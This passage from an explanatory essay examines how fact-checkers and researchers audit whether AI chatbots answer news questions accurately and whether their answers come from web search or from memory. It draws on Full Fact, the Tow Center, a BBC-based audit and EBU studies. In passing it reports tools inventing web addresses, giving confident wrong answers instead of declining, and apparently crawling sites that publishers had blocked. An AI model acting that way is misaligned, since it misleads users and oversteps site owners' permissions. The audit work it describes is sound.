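The new mistake also has several possible causes. Mamdani took office in January 2026, so Grok may have combined a correction from the new article with outdated information in its weights. It may instead have retrieved a page from before he took office, or misread a current one. Repeating the question with search switched off would test the first explanation, and seeing the retrieved pages would test the other two. Full Fact had only Grok's answers and any sources it cited.

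Comparing assistants can narrow down why an answer changed or stayed the same. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all identified a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, then gave the correct answer after Full Fact's article appeared. Three companies are unlikely to have fixed the same mistake independently at that moment, so new material on the web is the likelier cause. With an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok corrected its answer using Full Fact's work, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro repeated their mistake. The correction was online by then, but the two Gemini models may not have searched, may have missed it in a search, or may have found it and not relied on it.

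OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had reached the models through an API, a connection meant for software developers, and OpenAI said this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. It also objected that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date. Full Fact had sampled three of them because it can't tell which version people get in the apps.

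Google added that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the corrections were probably already online, so the retest can't show how Gemini would have answered there before the corrections existed. Nobody can repeat the original test, because the web has changed since then.

### Tracing a quotation to its source

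The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools can identify where a piece of text came from. Columbia Journalism Review described the test in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in March 2025. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each tool had to give the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

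The researchers chose only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results, so difficulty finding the article on the web couldn't explain a tool's failure. The article could still be missing from the tool's own search index, since some of the publishers blocked the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages.

The tools were generally bad at declining questions they couldn't answer accurately, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. Some tools cited copies of an article on other sites. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee correct citations.

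The tools also invented links. A search can't return a page that doesn't exist, so the model must have composed at least part of each invented address itself.

Several tools seemed to ignore publishers' requests not to crawl their sites. A correct answer about a blocked article suggests that the tool crawled the site anyway, but the tool could also have found a copy elsewhere, or the model could have learned the article in training. Only the company's crawling and search records would show which happened.

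### A large audit with a closed-book control

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model both with and without search, which most audits of public assistants don't do. Every day from February 9 to 22, 2026, a program wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. Six chatbots answered them at the same time with search on, producing 12,600 answers. The researchers also rewrote some of the English questions to include a subtle false premise, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person, and put these to four of the chatbots.

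| Model | Right answers | Responses citing the BBC | Right answers, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 6.9% | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 28.5% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 4.1% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 0.0% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 0.2% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 0.0% | – |

Accuracy was 89 to 97 percent with search and 51 to 61 percent in the closed-book control, which is good evidence that search supplied many of the answers. The closed-book scores are surprisingly high for news that broke after the models' cutoffs, but a model can score this high without knowing half the answers. Blind guessing among five options scores 20 percent, and choosing the most plausible option can do better. Some questions also asked about old facts. One, based on an article about the mayor of Keçiören, a district of Ankara, asked when the district had separated from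 its neighbour.

The multiple-choice format also raised scores obtained with search. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 percent.

According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, 38.8 percent of the 1,497 errors occurred because the chatbot found no sufficiently relevant page, and another 32.7 percent because it answered from a different source on the same subject. Three language models sorted the errors, so these shares are estimates. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot answered 10 percent, based on an English-language industry site that put the figure at 10 to 12 percent. The test counted this answer as wrong, although the case shows only that the two sources disagree.

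Such substitutions were most common in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia for Hindi questions more often than any Hindi news outlet. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made English sources more likely.

The citation figures are a poor measure of how well each chatbot searches. Claude answered 90 percent of the questions correctly without citing the BBC once, so it must have relied largely on other sources. Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to the BBC's restrictions on AI crawlers, which some companies respect more than others.

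A study led by Matthew DeVerna compared models working from memory, with web search, and with carefully selected evidence. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that the models judged claims poorly from memory, with macro-F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, and still did poorly with web search. The selected evidence helped much more, which also suggests that retrieval is the weak step.

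### Why audits report such different error rates

Audits that grade whole written answers report far more errors. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study with the BBC in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem, 31 percent had serious problems with sources, and 20 percent contained invented details or outdated information. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) covered an audit by the company Forum AI that used more than 3,100 questions. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one false claim in 25 percent of Gemini's answers, 41 percent of Claude's and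 43 percent of Grok's.

These figures are compatible with the high scores in the multiple-choice test. If an answer makes ten separate claims and each has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Longer answers are therefore more likely to contain a false claim, even when every claim is equally reliable.

Repeating an audit can reveal changes that a single round would miss. According to the EBU report, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent between two rounds of the BBC's own results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that Copilot had stopped quoting Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in March 2025. The Decoder reports that Copilot then began using the network's posts on the Russian social media site VK, so the false claims still reached the model.

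### Whether the assistant searched at all

In August 2026, the anonymous blog The AI Downside claimed that Google's Gemini often answers questions about current matters from memory without telling the user. *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web* (2026) argues that Google's software decides, question by question, whether the model gets its search tool. The post cites complaints in Google's help forum, leaked instructions for the model not to search "for this prompt", and a test by a Reddit user. In that test, Gemini searched when the user asked about the weather in English, but not when the user typed the Finnish word for weather.

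Weather suits such a test because the weights can't contain today's conditions. But this was one user's account, and forum complaints show only that people had the problem, not why. The blog acknowledges that it can't verify the leaked instructions. The model's visible reasoning, in which it noted that it had no search tool, is also weak evidence of how Google's software works. The blog's explanation is plausible, since Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that small differences in wording can affect whether a model searches, but only Google could confirm it.

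To tell whether an assistant looked up an answer, a tester needs to know whether the search tool was available for that particular question and whether the model used it. A company's general description of its search feature, such as "the assistant searches when it needs current information," does not establish either. A missing citation does not prove that the model answered without searching, because an assistant can read a page without citing it.

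### What companies would have to disclose

Full Fact cites the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC that there is now wide support for letting outside auditors examine AI companies' systems. For questions about where an answer came from, five kinds of access would be particularly useful:

| Access | What a tester could find out |
|---|---|
| A log of whether search was available and which queries the assistant sent | Whether the assistant looked anything up |
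| Saved copies of the text the model received, with dates | Whether the right answer, or an outdated one, was in the context |
| The exact model version, with the date of every change | Whether a change in the answers coincided with an update |
| The company's hidden instructions, with dates | Whether the rules for searching had changed |
| A way to rerun the same version with search off | What the model answers from its weights |

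Testers would need logs only for their own questions, so companies would not have to reveal what other people had asked. In the Mamdani case, the log might show that Grok received Full Fact's article and no page denying that he was mayor. If the same version of Grok then repeatedly answered, with search off, that he was not mayor, the most likely explanation would be outdated information in its weights. If it correctly named him as mayor, the tester would have to look for a misreading or a chance error instead.

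Even with all this access, a tester could not tell whether the model had used the page or its weights when both contained the information that Mamdani was mayor.
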